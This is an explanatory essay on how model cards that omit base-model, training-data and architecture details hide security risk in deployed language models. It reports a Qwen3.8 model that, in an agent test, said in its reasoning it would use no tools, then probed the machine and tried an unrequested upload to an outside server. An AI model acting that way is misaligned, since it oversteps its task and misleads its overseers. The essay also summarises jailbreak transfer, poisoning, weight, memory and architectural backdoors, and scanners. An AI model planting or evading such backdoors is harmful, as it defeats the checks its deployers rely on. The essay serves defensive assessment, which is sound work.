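# Model cards and security: how missing information about architecture and provenance hides risk in deployed models

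## What model cards, architecture and provenance are

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with an AI model to describe the model, how the developer made and tested it, and what it is for. Model cards were first designed mainly for people worried about unfair or unreliable results. Security teams now read them too, because many companies run models that somebody else made.

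Suppose an insurer wants software to sort its customers' letters, and a vendor offers a product that contains a language model. The insurer's security team must decide whether to let the model read the letters, with only the model's card to go on. Does the card contain enough information for that decision?

Red Hat, an open-source software company, describes a model on its own as a set of trained weights and mathematical operations. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, which training adjusts until the output is useful. The architecture is the design that determines what the computer does with those numbers. It includes the type of network, the number and size of its layers, and any special modules. Two models with the same architecture can behave quite differently because their weights differ.

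Suppose the insurer's model began at a large laboratory, which trained it on text from the web and posted the weights for anyone to download. That makes it an open-weight model. If the laboratory had kept the weights on its own servers and sold only the answers, the model would be closed. A small consultancy downloaded the weights, fine-tuned them (trained them further) on a few thousand insurance letters, and posted the result under a new name. The laboratory's model is the base model, and the consultancy's is a derived model. Merging two models, compressing one, or training a new one to imitate another's outputs also produces derived models. The vendor then built its product around the consultancy's model and sold it to the insurer.

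Provenance is the record of who produced each model in that chain, from which base, on what data and with what later changes. Any party can leave out the earlier history, and the next may never learn of it. This matters for security because problems can be introduced at any stage. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) warn that attackers can plant hidden functions in the components developers use to build AI systems. They add that organisations become more vulnerable as they rely more on pre-trained models, whether fine-tuned or used unchanged.

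### The card as Mitchell and colleagues designed it

The model card comes from Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a paper by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto that appeared at a conference in January 2019. Their worry was bias that surfaced only after release. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her own face, and she and other researchers went on to show that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. Mitchell and colleagues wanted users to see errors of this kind before they adopted a model. They proposed a record of one or two pages with nine sections:

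1. Model details: the developer, date, version, type of model, training approach, licence and a contact address.
2. Intended use: the uses and users the developer had in mind, and the uses to avoid.
3. Factors: the groups of people, instruments (such as cameras) and environments across which performance may vary.
4. Metrics: the performance measures, the reasons for choosing them, and any decision thresholds.
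5. Evaluation data: the datasets behind the reported results.
6. Training data: the same detail where possible, otherwise a minimum such as the mix of groups in the data.
7. Quantitative analyses: results for each factor alone and for combinations, such as age with gender.
8. Ethical considerations: sensitive data, effects on human life, mitigations, risks and harms, and especially fraught uses.
9. Caveats and recommendations: whatever the other sections leave out.

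Most of a model card breaks down the model's performance by group and condition. The paper's sample card for a smile detector shows that it wrongly labelled older men as smiling far more often than other groups, which a single accuracy figure would have hidden. A second sample card compares two versions of a toxic-comment classifier. The first did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian" and the later one did much better, so Mitchell and colleagues concluded that developers should update the card with each release.

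None of the nine sections in the model card template is devoted to security. It can come up under ethical considerations, where the prompt on risks and harms asks who might be harmed, how likely the harm is and how severe. A weakness that an attacker could exploit would fit there, though the prompt does not mention attackers. In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the template and found security only under ethical considerations, where it was not the focus. She proposes adding a tenth section on security.

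A security assessor can still learn something from the other sections. "Model type" covers the basic architecture, and Mitchell and colleagues wanted the version number partly so that readers could tie known bugs to the right release. But they also told developers that the section did not require them to reveal proprietary training techniques, and the prompts do not include the name of the base model. Their own smile detector card, for example, describes a network pretrained for face recognition and then fine-tuned to detect smiles, but does not identify the face recognition model.

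It would be unfair to blame the authors for much of this, because they were thinking of classifiers with a narrow job. *EvalCards* (2025), a later proposal for reporting test results, points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety evaluations. The original guidance lists intended readers including software developers, policymakers, people affected by a model's decisions, and organisations deciding whether to adopt a technology, such as the insurer. The list does not include anyone whose job is to look for security weaknesses.

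### Datasheets, system cards and bills of materials

Three other documents are easy to confuse with the model card. The simplest way to tell them apart is by who reads each one and what that reader has to decide.

A datasheet describes a dataset for the people who create it and the people deciding whether and how to use it. It records why the dataset's makers created it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, what others may use it for, and who maintains it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) took the idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. A datasheet for the consultancy's training letters would help the insurer's team. However, Gebru and colleagues did not intend datasheets for two uses that a security assessor would especially want, tracking provenance and proving what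 a dataset contains.

A system card covers the whole product around a model. According to Red Hat, developers read a model card when choosing a model for an application, while customers read a system card before they buy, subscribe to or use the finished service. Red Hat says it should list the system's architecture and components, the models inside, the data used to train or supplement them, and the security and safety problems the maker has fixed, with dates. Since the insurer is buying a product, a system card would suit its team better than the model card it has.

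A bill of materials is written mainly for programs to read. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) calls a software bill of materials a "nested inventory". It lists each component of a piece of software, then the components inside those, in a machine-readable format. CISA updated its minimum elements for these documents in 2026 with partner agencies from more than a dozen countries. Each entry should include a producer, a name, a version, an identifier for finding the component in databases, and a hash, which is a short string computed from a file's contents that changes if anyone alters the file. People who make, buy or run the software use this information, often to decide urgently which machines to fix.

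Under CISA's rules, whoever writes a software inventory should state that a component's provenance is unknown if there is no clear indication of who produced it. Model cards have no equivalent rule. If a card has no field for the base model, readers may be unable to tell from it whether the model was trained from scratch or built on an undisclosed one. CISA's elements also apply to AI software, but the agency accepts that AI may need further fields and leaves those to others. According to Paubox's *CISA updates SBOM guidance with ten new data fields*, CISA and its Group of Seven partners had issued separate guidance on AI that May.

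### How a vulnerability assessment works in ordinary software

Bills of materials exist because of how security teams check software. NIST's glossary defines *vulnerability assessment* as a systematic examination of a system or product to judge whether its security measures are adequate and to find deficiencies. One version of the definition extends it to any "supply chain element", which surely includes a model from an outside supplier.

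Much of the work of securing software is matching known flaws to the programs a company runs. After someone reports a flaw, an authorised organisation gives it a number in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list and publishes a record of the affected products and versions. The security team, or more often its scanner, compares these records with an inventory of the company's software. If there is a match, the team assesses how serious the flaw is in its own setting and installs a fix. The scanner cannot check a component that the inventory omits, and it does not report the omission.

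In December 2021 a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free logging component included in thousands of other software packages. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *CSRB Review*, based on a US government inquiry with input from nearly 80 organisations and individuals, found that many companies could not quickly tell where they had the vulnerable code. According to the board's full report, as quoted by HSToday, Log4j had no "customer list" or list of the products that contained it.

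The evidence that inventories would have solved the problem is thin. FedScoop reported that none of the organisations the board canvassed had used a software inventory to find Log4j, and that some had no inventory, partly because standard formats were lacking. The episode therefore shows the harm of not knowing your components, but it is much weaker evidence of how well a bill of materials works under pressure. Even with good records, matching a published flaw to the products it affects is error-prone. At a forum that the CVE Program (2026) held in July, Aubrey Olandt of Red Hat blamed the difficulty on inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers, which lead to false alarms and manual work.

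### How far the comparison with AI models goes

Part of this applies directly to the insurer's product, which contains plenty of ordinary software, including the library that loads the weights and the server that passes letters to the model. Flaws in this software get CVE numbers like any others. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* gives the example of file formats for weights that let an attacker hide code that runs when a program opens the file. The flaw is in the format and the loading software, and a team with an inventory can look it up.

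A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer tried to prevent. NVIDIA argues that a jailbroken model is still doing what its weights make it do, and that the fault belongs to the application that let the hostile prompt through, much as a website is at fault if it passes a stranger's commands to its database. It adds that every model is open to such attacks, so numbering them model by model would help nobody. It allows one possible exception for weights deliberately trained to contain a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen trigger, because a list can track that specific file.

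NVIDIA publishes models and so has a stake in the answer, but others take a similar position. OpenAI's (2025) policy on CVE numbers excludes jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and generally excludes flaws on the company's own servers. A working group reporting to the CVE Board, which oversees the list, has also attributed most issues to the applications of models and few to the models themselves. A technical reason is that conventional disclosure assumes a system is either exploited or not, but according to *FLARE-AI* (2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI, models have no such distinct states. For example, a model may refuse a prompt nine times and comply on the tenth.

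Vulnerability lists made for AI do little to fill the gap. The best known is perhaps the AI Vulnerability Database, to which volunteers submit weaknesses. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counted 40 public entries in it, 13 for 2022 and 27 for 2023. With so few entries, an insurer that found no record of its own model there would have learned almost nothing about whether the model was secure.

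NVIDIA's argument seems right about attacks that work on every model and about the single poisoned file. It is weaker on flaws shared by some models but not all, such as one that a hundred derived models inherit from their base model. The people running those models would benefit from a warning, but they could act on it only if they knew what their model came from. Reading the source code would not help them much because, as Appel notes, code reveals far less about a machine learning system than about conventional software, and the data matters far more.

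### What an attacker knows

The danger of a weakness also depends on how much the attacker knows. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a survey of attacks on machine learning, writes complete knowledge as θ = (D, X, f, w), where D is the training data, X the features that the model takes as input, f the learning algorithm and w the trained weights. An attacker may know all, some or none of these.

Vassilev and colleagues use the standard names for attacks according to how much the attacker knows. They define these names for models that predict or classify, but people also apply them to language models. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers study the case mainly to test a system against the worst that could happen. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about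 how the system works inside, but may be able to send it inputs and see its outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights, or the weights but not the training data.

Limiting an attacker to partial or minimal knowledge of a model protects it less than one might expect. *Wild Patterns* describes how an attacker can train a substitute model, develop an attack using full access to it, and then test whether the attack also works on the target. It often does, and it is more likely to work the more closely the substitute resembles the target.

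Open weights make this easier still, because anyone who downloads the consultancy's model has its architecture and weights, and lacks at most the training data. If the vendor will not name the model inside its product, the insurer's own team has only black-box access. It can send in letters and read the replies, but it would know less about the system than an outsider who worked out which model it was.

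## What stays hidden when the base model and training data are not named

The insurer's team can do a good deal without knowing which model is in the vendor's product. It can send in hostile letters, count how often the model misbehaves, and decide from the results. Why should the name of the base model matter as well? The usual argument goes roughly like this:

1. Derived models inherit security weaknesses from their base models.
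2. Security assessors use a model's ancestry to decide which tests to run and which published warnings apply to it.
3. When nobody has named the base model, assessors do not run those tests or act on those warnings.
4. Therefore known weaknesses go unnoticed in products that contain them.

Researchers have tested the claim about inheritance directly, and it mostly holds up, with one large qualification. Much less evidence supports the claim about what assessors fail to do when a model card doesn't name the base model.

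### Whether weaknesses carry over

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, set up something close to the insurer's situation. They took several pretrained language models that anyone can download, and five fine-tuned versions of each. With full access to a pretrained model, they produced prompts that jailbroke it. They then tried the same prompts on fine-tuned models that their imagined attacker could not query or inspect. They scored each pairing by its transfer success rate:

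transfer success rate = (prompts that jailbreak both the source model and the target model) ÷ (all prompts tried)

Jailbreak prompts made on a model's own base transferred to it significantly better than prompts made on an unrelated model, in every setting tested. The measure counts a prompt that fails on the source model as a failure to transfer, so a source that resists jailbreaks gets a low score whatever the target. This alone can't explain the result, because it would make the same source best against every target, and the best source for each target was the target's own base.

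Tan and colleagues also looked for a cause. A language model turns each prompt into lists of intermediate numbers, called hidden states, before it produces any text. They found that a simple classifier given only the base model's hidden states could tell which jailbreaks would carry over to fine-tuned versions. So the weakness seems to be present before fine-tuning starts, and a consultancy that trains on insurance letters has no particular reason to remove it. This finding led them to a lightweight defence that reduces the transfer without making the fine-tuned model worse at its task.

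Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated Ensemble Attack*, studied Alibaba's Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model that takes images as well as text, in two sizes of about 2 billion and 7 billion weights. They fine-tuned it in four ways, from updating only the language part to updating the whole model. They used two training sets, one with 205,000 general examples and one with 3,927 examples meant to make the model safer. They then built hostile images using only the base model and tried them on the fine-tuned versions.

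Ordinary jailbreak images rarely transferred, and many that worked on the base model failed after the whole model was fine-tuned. Only an attack designed to survive changes in the weights transferred reliably, with a success rate above 86.5%, and it worked even on the versions trained for safety. However, Wang and colleagues counted a success when the model opened with an expected phrase of agreement and used no refusal words, so an answer could count without helping anyone do harm. Their second measure, the share of outputs that automatic classifiers rated toxic on a set of difficult prompts, was about 49.5%. Both figures come from a single family of models.

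Fine-tuning seems to break many attacks, but Wang and colleagues think the failed attacks create a "deceptive sense of safety", and I find no reason in their results to disagree. The practical lesson applies as much to careless assessors as to vendors who don't name the base model or training data.

Even when a team knows the base model, it learns very little from seeing old attacks fail on the fine-tuned model. Knowing the base model helps narrow the search, but the team still has to build tests that account for the fine-tuning.

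A model inherits its base model's good properties less reliably than its bad ones. In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA published a joint paper on the risks of open-weight models, summarized in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. They warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections while its performance on ordinary tasks stays the same. The insurer therefore cannot assume that the consultancy's model still refuses what the laboratory's model refused, even if it sorts letters just as well.

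### Why the training data matters too

Naming the base model reveals only part of a model's origins, because the consultancy also added training data. Two findings from 2025 are relevant to what that data can pass on to the model.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and fine-tuned a "student" model on them. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal over 60% of the time, against 12% before. They repeated the experiment with a teacher that earlier training had made malicious, and removed numbers with sinister associations. The student still gave harmful answers to about a tenth of neutral questions, while control models almost never did.

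The trait usually passed from teacher to student only when the two shared a base model. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher takes one small training step, then one small step by the student towards imitating the teacher, on any inputs, cannot move the student away from the teacher's trait. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem supports the experimental results without fully explaining them.

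Later work reproduced the effect but found it fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of words or word fragments where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Masking these mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually did too. Subliminal learning is a laboratory result with no known cases of harm. Still, it gives an assessor a reason to ask which model generated the training data and whether it shares a base with the model under review, since someone reading the data alone would see only numbers.

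The other finding concerns poisoning, in which an attacker slips harmful examples into training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. About 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Many people had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The backdoor was harmless, making the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase, and the experiments left open whether the result holds for much larger models or subtler behaviour.

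Fine-tuning may need even fewer poisoned examples. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes a demonstration by Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer who also works for the software security company Semgrep. After ten poisoned training examples, her model reliably wrote code with a flaw that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine. It took her about an hour and less than $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. This is one researcher's demonstration rather than a replication of a controlled study, and it covers fine-tuning, whereas the 250-document result comes from training models from scratch. But both suggest that poisoning a model takes few resources. Dir.bg's *Отравянето на отворени AI модели струва под 100 долара* carries a statement in Bulgarian from Semgrep's researchers, who say that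 public weights give people almost no ability to predict what a model will do.

If a training dataset is named and somebody later discovers that it contains poison, everyone who trained on it can find out that they are affected, in the way that companies with a list of components could have traced Log4j. Nobody will find 250 poisoned documents by reading through a modern training set. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report* quotes the technical report for Qwen 3, which describes 36 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words) in 119 languages. The index still gave Alibaba a score of 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

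### What an assessor does with the name

Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to keep monitoring an open-weight model after they deploy it. According to Help Net Security, the things to watch include new variants of the model, changes to the repositories that distribute it, new misuse techniques and newly reported vulnerabilities. To find any of these, a company needs a name to search for. The insurer will probably find nothing if it searches for the consultancy's model, but a search for the laboratory's model may turn up years of published attacks and whatever that model's other users have noticed.

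A publisher's name is a poor guide to which base model a model was built on. *Models Don't Have Passports*, a paper from Cisco and the AI company VAIL, studies NVIDIA's Nemotron models, some of which have weights from Alibaba's Qwen in their documented lineage. A company with stricter checks for Chinese models might well skip them for a model from an American chipmaker. Cisco and VAIL use the term "provenance entanglement" to describe how a model can inherit weights, synthetic training data and other parts from developers in several countries while its label names only one country. Cisco acknowledges that the label helps identify the accountable developer and the applicable law, but argues that it does not establish technical independence. The link between Nemotron and Qwen could be studied because NVIDIA had documented it.

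No study seems to compare assessments done with and without the base model's name, so the effect of leaving it out is harder to determine. A determined team could still run attacks developed on each of the popular open-weight families, and it might guess the base from the model's style or mistakes. But Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the attacks most worth trying are those built against the right base, so a team that does not know the base has to repeat the laborious work of building attacks for several candidates.

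Guessing helps even less with warnings, because a team that treats every warning about every model as its own will soon stop reading them. The third premise is therefore too strong. A more defensible version is that assessors who don't know the base model's name run fewer relevant tests, spend more effort on them, and cannot tell which warnings apply to their model.

### Whether testing the model's behaviour is enough

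An insurer has some reason to test the model itself rather than rely on its ancestry. Fine-tuning changes models, so judging one by its family can be too harsh or too lenient, and direct tests can find problems that nobody has published. Microsoft and NVIDIA do not argue against testing, but they want companies to establish provenance first, partly by checking a cryptographic signature that ties the file to its publisher. If a model is unsigned, they want companies to record its integrity as an open risk. Their reason is that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves".

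Rare behaviour shows how much testing this can take. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability p on each call, and that calls are independent. The chance of seeing it at least once in n calls is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour appears in one of every 100,000 calls on average, a test of 10,000 calls has less than a 10% chance of catching it. To reach 95%, the team would need about 300,000 calls. A backdoor is harder to catch because the tester does not know the trigger. Without the trigger, the chance that any one call produces the behaviour is close to zero, and making more calls does not raise that chance.

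Researchers at ProjectDiscovery, a security company, hid a backdoor in Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. When they ran the modified model in Codex CLI, OpenAI's AI coding tool, it leaked the project's credentials once the trigger appeared. According to Help Net Security, the researchers concluded that almost none of the checks companies run today would detect such a model.

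The example is a stronger argument for documenting provenance than for naming the base model. A card that truthfully named Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the base would not have exposed the backdoor, because later training introduced it. If someone passed the file off as Alibaba's original, comparing the two files would reveal the switch. If someone presented it as an honest fine-tune, readers would expect the weights to differ, so they would need to know who fine-tuned it and on what data.

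Besides asking questions and reading the answers, testers can use a scanner that Microsoft has built for open-weight language models, which Xakep's *В Microsoft создали сканер для обнаружения бэкдоров в LLM* (2026) describes in Russian. It relies on three signs of a backdoor: when the trigger appears, the model's attention fixes on it and the output becomes much less random; the model tends to have memorised the poisoned examples, and so can be made to leak them; and approximate versions of the trigger often work too. The scanner extracts memorised text, picks out suspicious fragments and scores them, without needing to know the backdoor in advance. But it needs the model's files, works best on backdoors with predictable outputs, and may miss more complicated ones. The insurer could not run it, because it sees only the vendor's product.

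### The dispute over Qwen3.8-Flash-Next

A dispute in autumn 2026 shows how far testing can get when the training record is missing. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model, in August. According to Cornelißen's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026), by late October people had downloaded it more than three million times from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and had published many compressed versions and coding variants. On October 26 the Canadian company Cohere published *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, which challenged the common belief that data cannot leave a company that runs the model on its own servers.

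*Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026) describes what happened when Cohere ran the model on a Microsoft benchmark for AI agents that do a security analyst's work. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. Instead, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer tools the machine had, read its network settings, and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba storage address in Beijing. Just before, it had written in its reasoning that it would use no tools. The upload failed because Cohere's sandbox, a sealed test environment, had no route to the internet.

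The behaviour turned up in fewer than one call in 100,000, and a clean re-run of the same prompt produced a correct rule. By Cohere's estimate, that could still mean as many as 100 incidents a week for a company whose agents take 10 million turns in that time. Cohere looked for a trigger by having the model finish the opening words of that command several hundred times. Between 23% and 36% of these completions pointed to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. After Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share with hosts on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%.

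Cohere sells its own models to businesses and governments as a "sovereign AI" provider, and Reuters' *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* notes that it competes with Qwen. Cohere said it could not tell whether the behaviour was deliberate or left over from training, and it did not claim to have found a backdoor. Outside researchers favoured the second explanation. According to The Indian Express, they argue that Alibaba probably trained the model to act as an agent using thousands of practice tasks. If those tasks routinely saved files to Alibaba's own cloud, the model would have learned to save files there by default. Critics also objected that starting the command for the model steers it towards the behaviour and does not measure how often the model does this on its own.

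Cohere responded by releasing the raw records and a script for reproducing its tests, which others then examined. In *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026), Check Point replayed the unfinished upload command 64 times. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the replays produced 52 different destinations, some of them invalid. This is hard to reconcile with a planted instruction to send data to one fixed address. However, Check Point acknowledged that the replays began after the model had already started a network command, so they cannot show how often an ordinary task leads to an unrequested upload.

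Colville describes two more follow-ups in *Closing in on Mythos 5*. Zenity Labs, which studies the security of AI agents, looked at a related behavior, contacting an Alibaba server in Singapore. It found that the behavior began with the Qwen3.8 family. A clear trigger is the classic sign of a deliberate backdoor, and Zenity Labs could not find one. The evaluator Vals AI found that the model often hallucinated when it made those requests. According to Colville, the companies that reproduced Cohere's findings all thought an accident was more likely, but none ruled out a backdoor.

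More replays would probably not settle the dispute, because both sides' explanations predict rare, messy attempts to reach Alibaba's servers. A description of the practice tasks and the storage addresses in them would help considerably in choosing between the explanations, but only Alibaba has one. The company had not commented when the story broke. The base model's name was never in doubt, so this case concerns only undisclosed training.

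People running the model could act without waiting for an answer. Wes recommends withholding broad autonomy from it until someone has investigated, and removing network access from any task that does not need it. This is good advice for any model, and perhaps the best argument that provenance matters less than its advocates think, since Cohere's sandbox stopped the upload without anyone knowing why the model had attempted it. But blocking network access would not stop the insurer's model from mishandling a letter that contains a hidden instruction. People also need a reason to tighten permissions on a tool that already works, and the warning gave one only to those who knew they were running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next or a model made from it.

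### Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0

Users can end up not knowing which base model a product was built on. In March 2026 Cursor, whose editor helps programmers write code with AI, announced Composer 2 as its own new coding model and did not mention a base. Within days a user found an identifier in the product's traffic that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Lee Robinson of Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 had started from an open model, and said that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to make the final model. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that leaving Kimi out of the announcement was a mistake. Moonshot said that Cursor had used its model under an authorised commercial arrangement.

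Rakuten, the Japanese online retailer, released Rakuten AI 3.0 the same month, with support from a Japanese government programme. Its announcement credited the open-source community in general terms. Users who opened the model's configuration file found the architecture of DeepSeek V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and concluded that Rakuten had fine-tuned DeepSeek's model. The architecture label does not prove that, because a company can train new weights using another company's architecture. A line in the model card naming the base model, or stating that there was none, would have answered the question.

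The public complaints about Composer 2 and Rakuten AI 3.0 concerned credit, licences and candour, and neither episode produced evidence of security harm such as leaked data or a backdoor. But users who were not told the base model could not look for risks inherited from it. A company that let Composer 2 work on its source code had no reason to follow research on Kimi K2.5. In October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products. The Indian Express reports that the order also banned buying third-party services developed using DeepSeek, and an agency could comply with that only if it knew which services those were.

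Both discoveries depended on luck. Cursor left an identifier where a user could see it, and Rakuten published its files. A vendor that serves a model from its own machines and renames it carefully would leave neither clue, so the known cases are a poor guide to the total number.

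## What stays hidden when the architecture is not documented

Suppose the vendor gives way and tells the insurer that its product runs on a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The security team can now look up warnings about that model. It still has to find out how the network works, what else came with the weights, and what the vendor has built around them. People use "architecture" loosely for all three, so it helps to separate them:

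- The network design is the architecture in the strict sense.
- The shipped files are what someone needs to run the model. They include the file format, the code that loads the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the pieces the model reads), the prompt template and any compression.
- The surrounding system is everything the vendor puts between the customer and the model, such as routers that choose which model answers, filters, document search and tools.

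Each architecture has weaknesses that come only from a particular design choice. An assessor who does not know about that choice has no reason to look for the weaknesses.

### A backdoor in the memory

Most language models store what they have learned in the same weights they use to process every word. A few new ones add a separate memory, which is a huge table of learned values. As the model reads, a fixed formula turns the last two or three tokens into row numbers, and the model fetches those rows. It then adds them to its hidden state. Leaving out one smoothing step, the calculation is

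new state = h + α · W · e

where h is the hidden state, e the fetched rows, and W a learned matrix that converts e into the form the rest of the network uses. The gate, α, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the memory gets through. The model computes it by comparing h with e, so the same rows can matter a lot in one sentence and hardly at all in another.

Alibaba's *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) explains that the memory is attractive because it adds capacity with negligible extra computation, and because the table can be stored in a server's ordinary memory instead of on its graphics processors. Cornelißen puts the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next at 51 billion of the model's 176 billion parameters, and Hugging Face's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash* puts the memory in that model at 196 billion.

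Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) tested in *BadEngram* whether such a memory could hide a backdoor while the rest of the model stayed exactly as its developer made it. The team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, first built a small model of 14.2 million parameters that only sorted inputs into five classes. After they altered its memory, the model gave the attacker's answer on 96.6% of inputs that contained the trigger and on 0.1% of matching inputs without it. It still classified 99.6% of ordinary inputs correctly.

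Because the model was so small, they could also show that the altered memory was both necessary and sufficient for the attack. When they replaced the fetched values with the original ones, or held the gates shut, the attack worked at most 0.32% of the time, even though the trigger was still in the input. When they fed the altered memory's output into an untouched model, the attack again worked 96.6% of the time.

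They then altered Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, changing only the six blocks of weights that control how fetched values enter the network and leaving the main network and the lookup table untouched. Those blocks hold 32.8 million parameters, or 0.019% of the model. (This figure is for Qwen, not the small model, as Help Net Security reports.) They tested a separately altered copy on each of HarmBench and AdvBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and put a jailbreak prompt around every request. The results table gives the share of requests that drew genuinely harmful answers.

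| Model | Trigger in the prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original | Yes | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered | No | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered | Yes | 47.8% | 64.0% |

A tester who did not know the trigger would have found nothing wrong. Without it, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request and the original with two. The altered model answered 84 of 100 simple factual questions correctly and the original 87, a difference well within chance. Even with the trigger, the attack failed on about half of the HarmBench requests, and it was tested on the assumption that the victim would load the altered file.

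Comparing the altered file with the original exposed the change at once, because exactly six blocks differed. No block had been added or removed, and the file's descriptive metadata was identical. Fogel and colleagues propose that the publisher sign a list of every file's hash, which a program checks before it loads the model. Their version accepted the original and rejected the altered copy. Checking only the main network or only the memory table would have passed the altered model. Even a full check cannot help if the publisher signed a malicious file.

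A useful line in a model card would therefore name the memory module, identify the files that hold it, and give signed hashes for those files. The name helps because DeepSeek's design, called Engram, allows a company to distribute the memory separately from the main network and keep it in storage where staff expect routine updates. A team that does not know the memory exists could carefully verify the main network without checking the memory. The name adds less for a team that checks every hash, since that team would catch the swap without having heard of gated memory. Alibaba's card also does mention the table.

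Because the consultancy fine-tuned the insurer's copy, no published hash will match it. The team would have to compare the weights directly and judge whether the differences look like the result of fine-tuning or of tampering.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor, which they call Lazarus, by modifying fewer than ten neurons that rarely activate. They found that advanced AI agents could often spot such edits when asked to audit the weights, but that reliable detection required the original model for comparison. Their rule of thumb is that legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while a backdoor makes large changes to a few.

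That rule is harder to apply to a model with a memory. Researchers have proposed specialising a model, or teaching it about a particular user, by editing only the memory. A legitimate derived model might therefore differ from its base in much the same place as a BadEngram copy. If the card stated which parts the consultancy had trained, the insurer could at least check that statement against the files.

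A model's design also determines which security tools will work on it. Microsoft's backdoor scanner looks partly for telltale patterns in a model's attention, and The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it works across common GPT-style models. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a different design. According to the SGLang team, whose software runs the model, 36 of its 48 layers replace standard attention with a mechanism that compresses everything read so far into a fixed-size state. A clean scan might mean much less for this model than for an older one, and an assessor who knew only the product's brand name could not know that.

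### Backdoors in the design itself

BadEngram and Lazarus both change weights, but another kind of backdoor needs no particular weights. A network's design is a sequence of operations, called its computational graph, and an attacker can add operations to it. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) first demonstrated this on image classifiers. The altered design spoiled the prediction when it detected a checkerboard pattern, and it could still do so after the victim retrained the network from scratch on clean data. The backdoor did not always work, and it could not steer the model towards a chosen answer.

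*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) describes backdoors built into a model's architecture. The added operations are fixed and contain no trainable weights, so training cannot adjust them, and the paper shows mathematically that the backdoor can survive any amount of training. In tests on small images, the altered models performed as well as clean ones until the trigger appeared. The security company HiddenLayer reports that its own version, ShadowLogic, also survives conversion between file formats.

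Printing a summary of the model's layers will not reveal such a backdoor, because the added operations do not show up at that level. Reading the code is only a little better. Langford and colleagues gave 11 students from a university computer science department, about half of them doctoral candidates, two minutes to find anything suspicious in a model's code. The students identified the backdoor in 37% of cases. Before anyone had warned them, they had preferred the backdoored model in a third of the pairs they compared, mostly because of coding style and familiarity. Langford and colleagues acknowledge that the group is too small for statistical conclusions. They also found that language models did better at the task than people.

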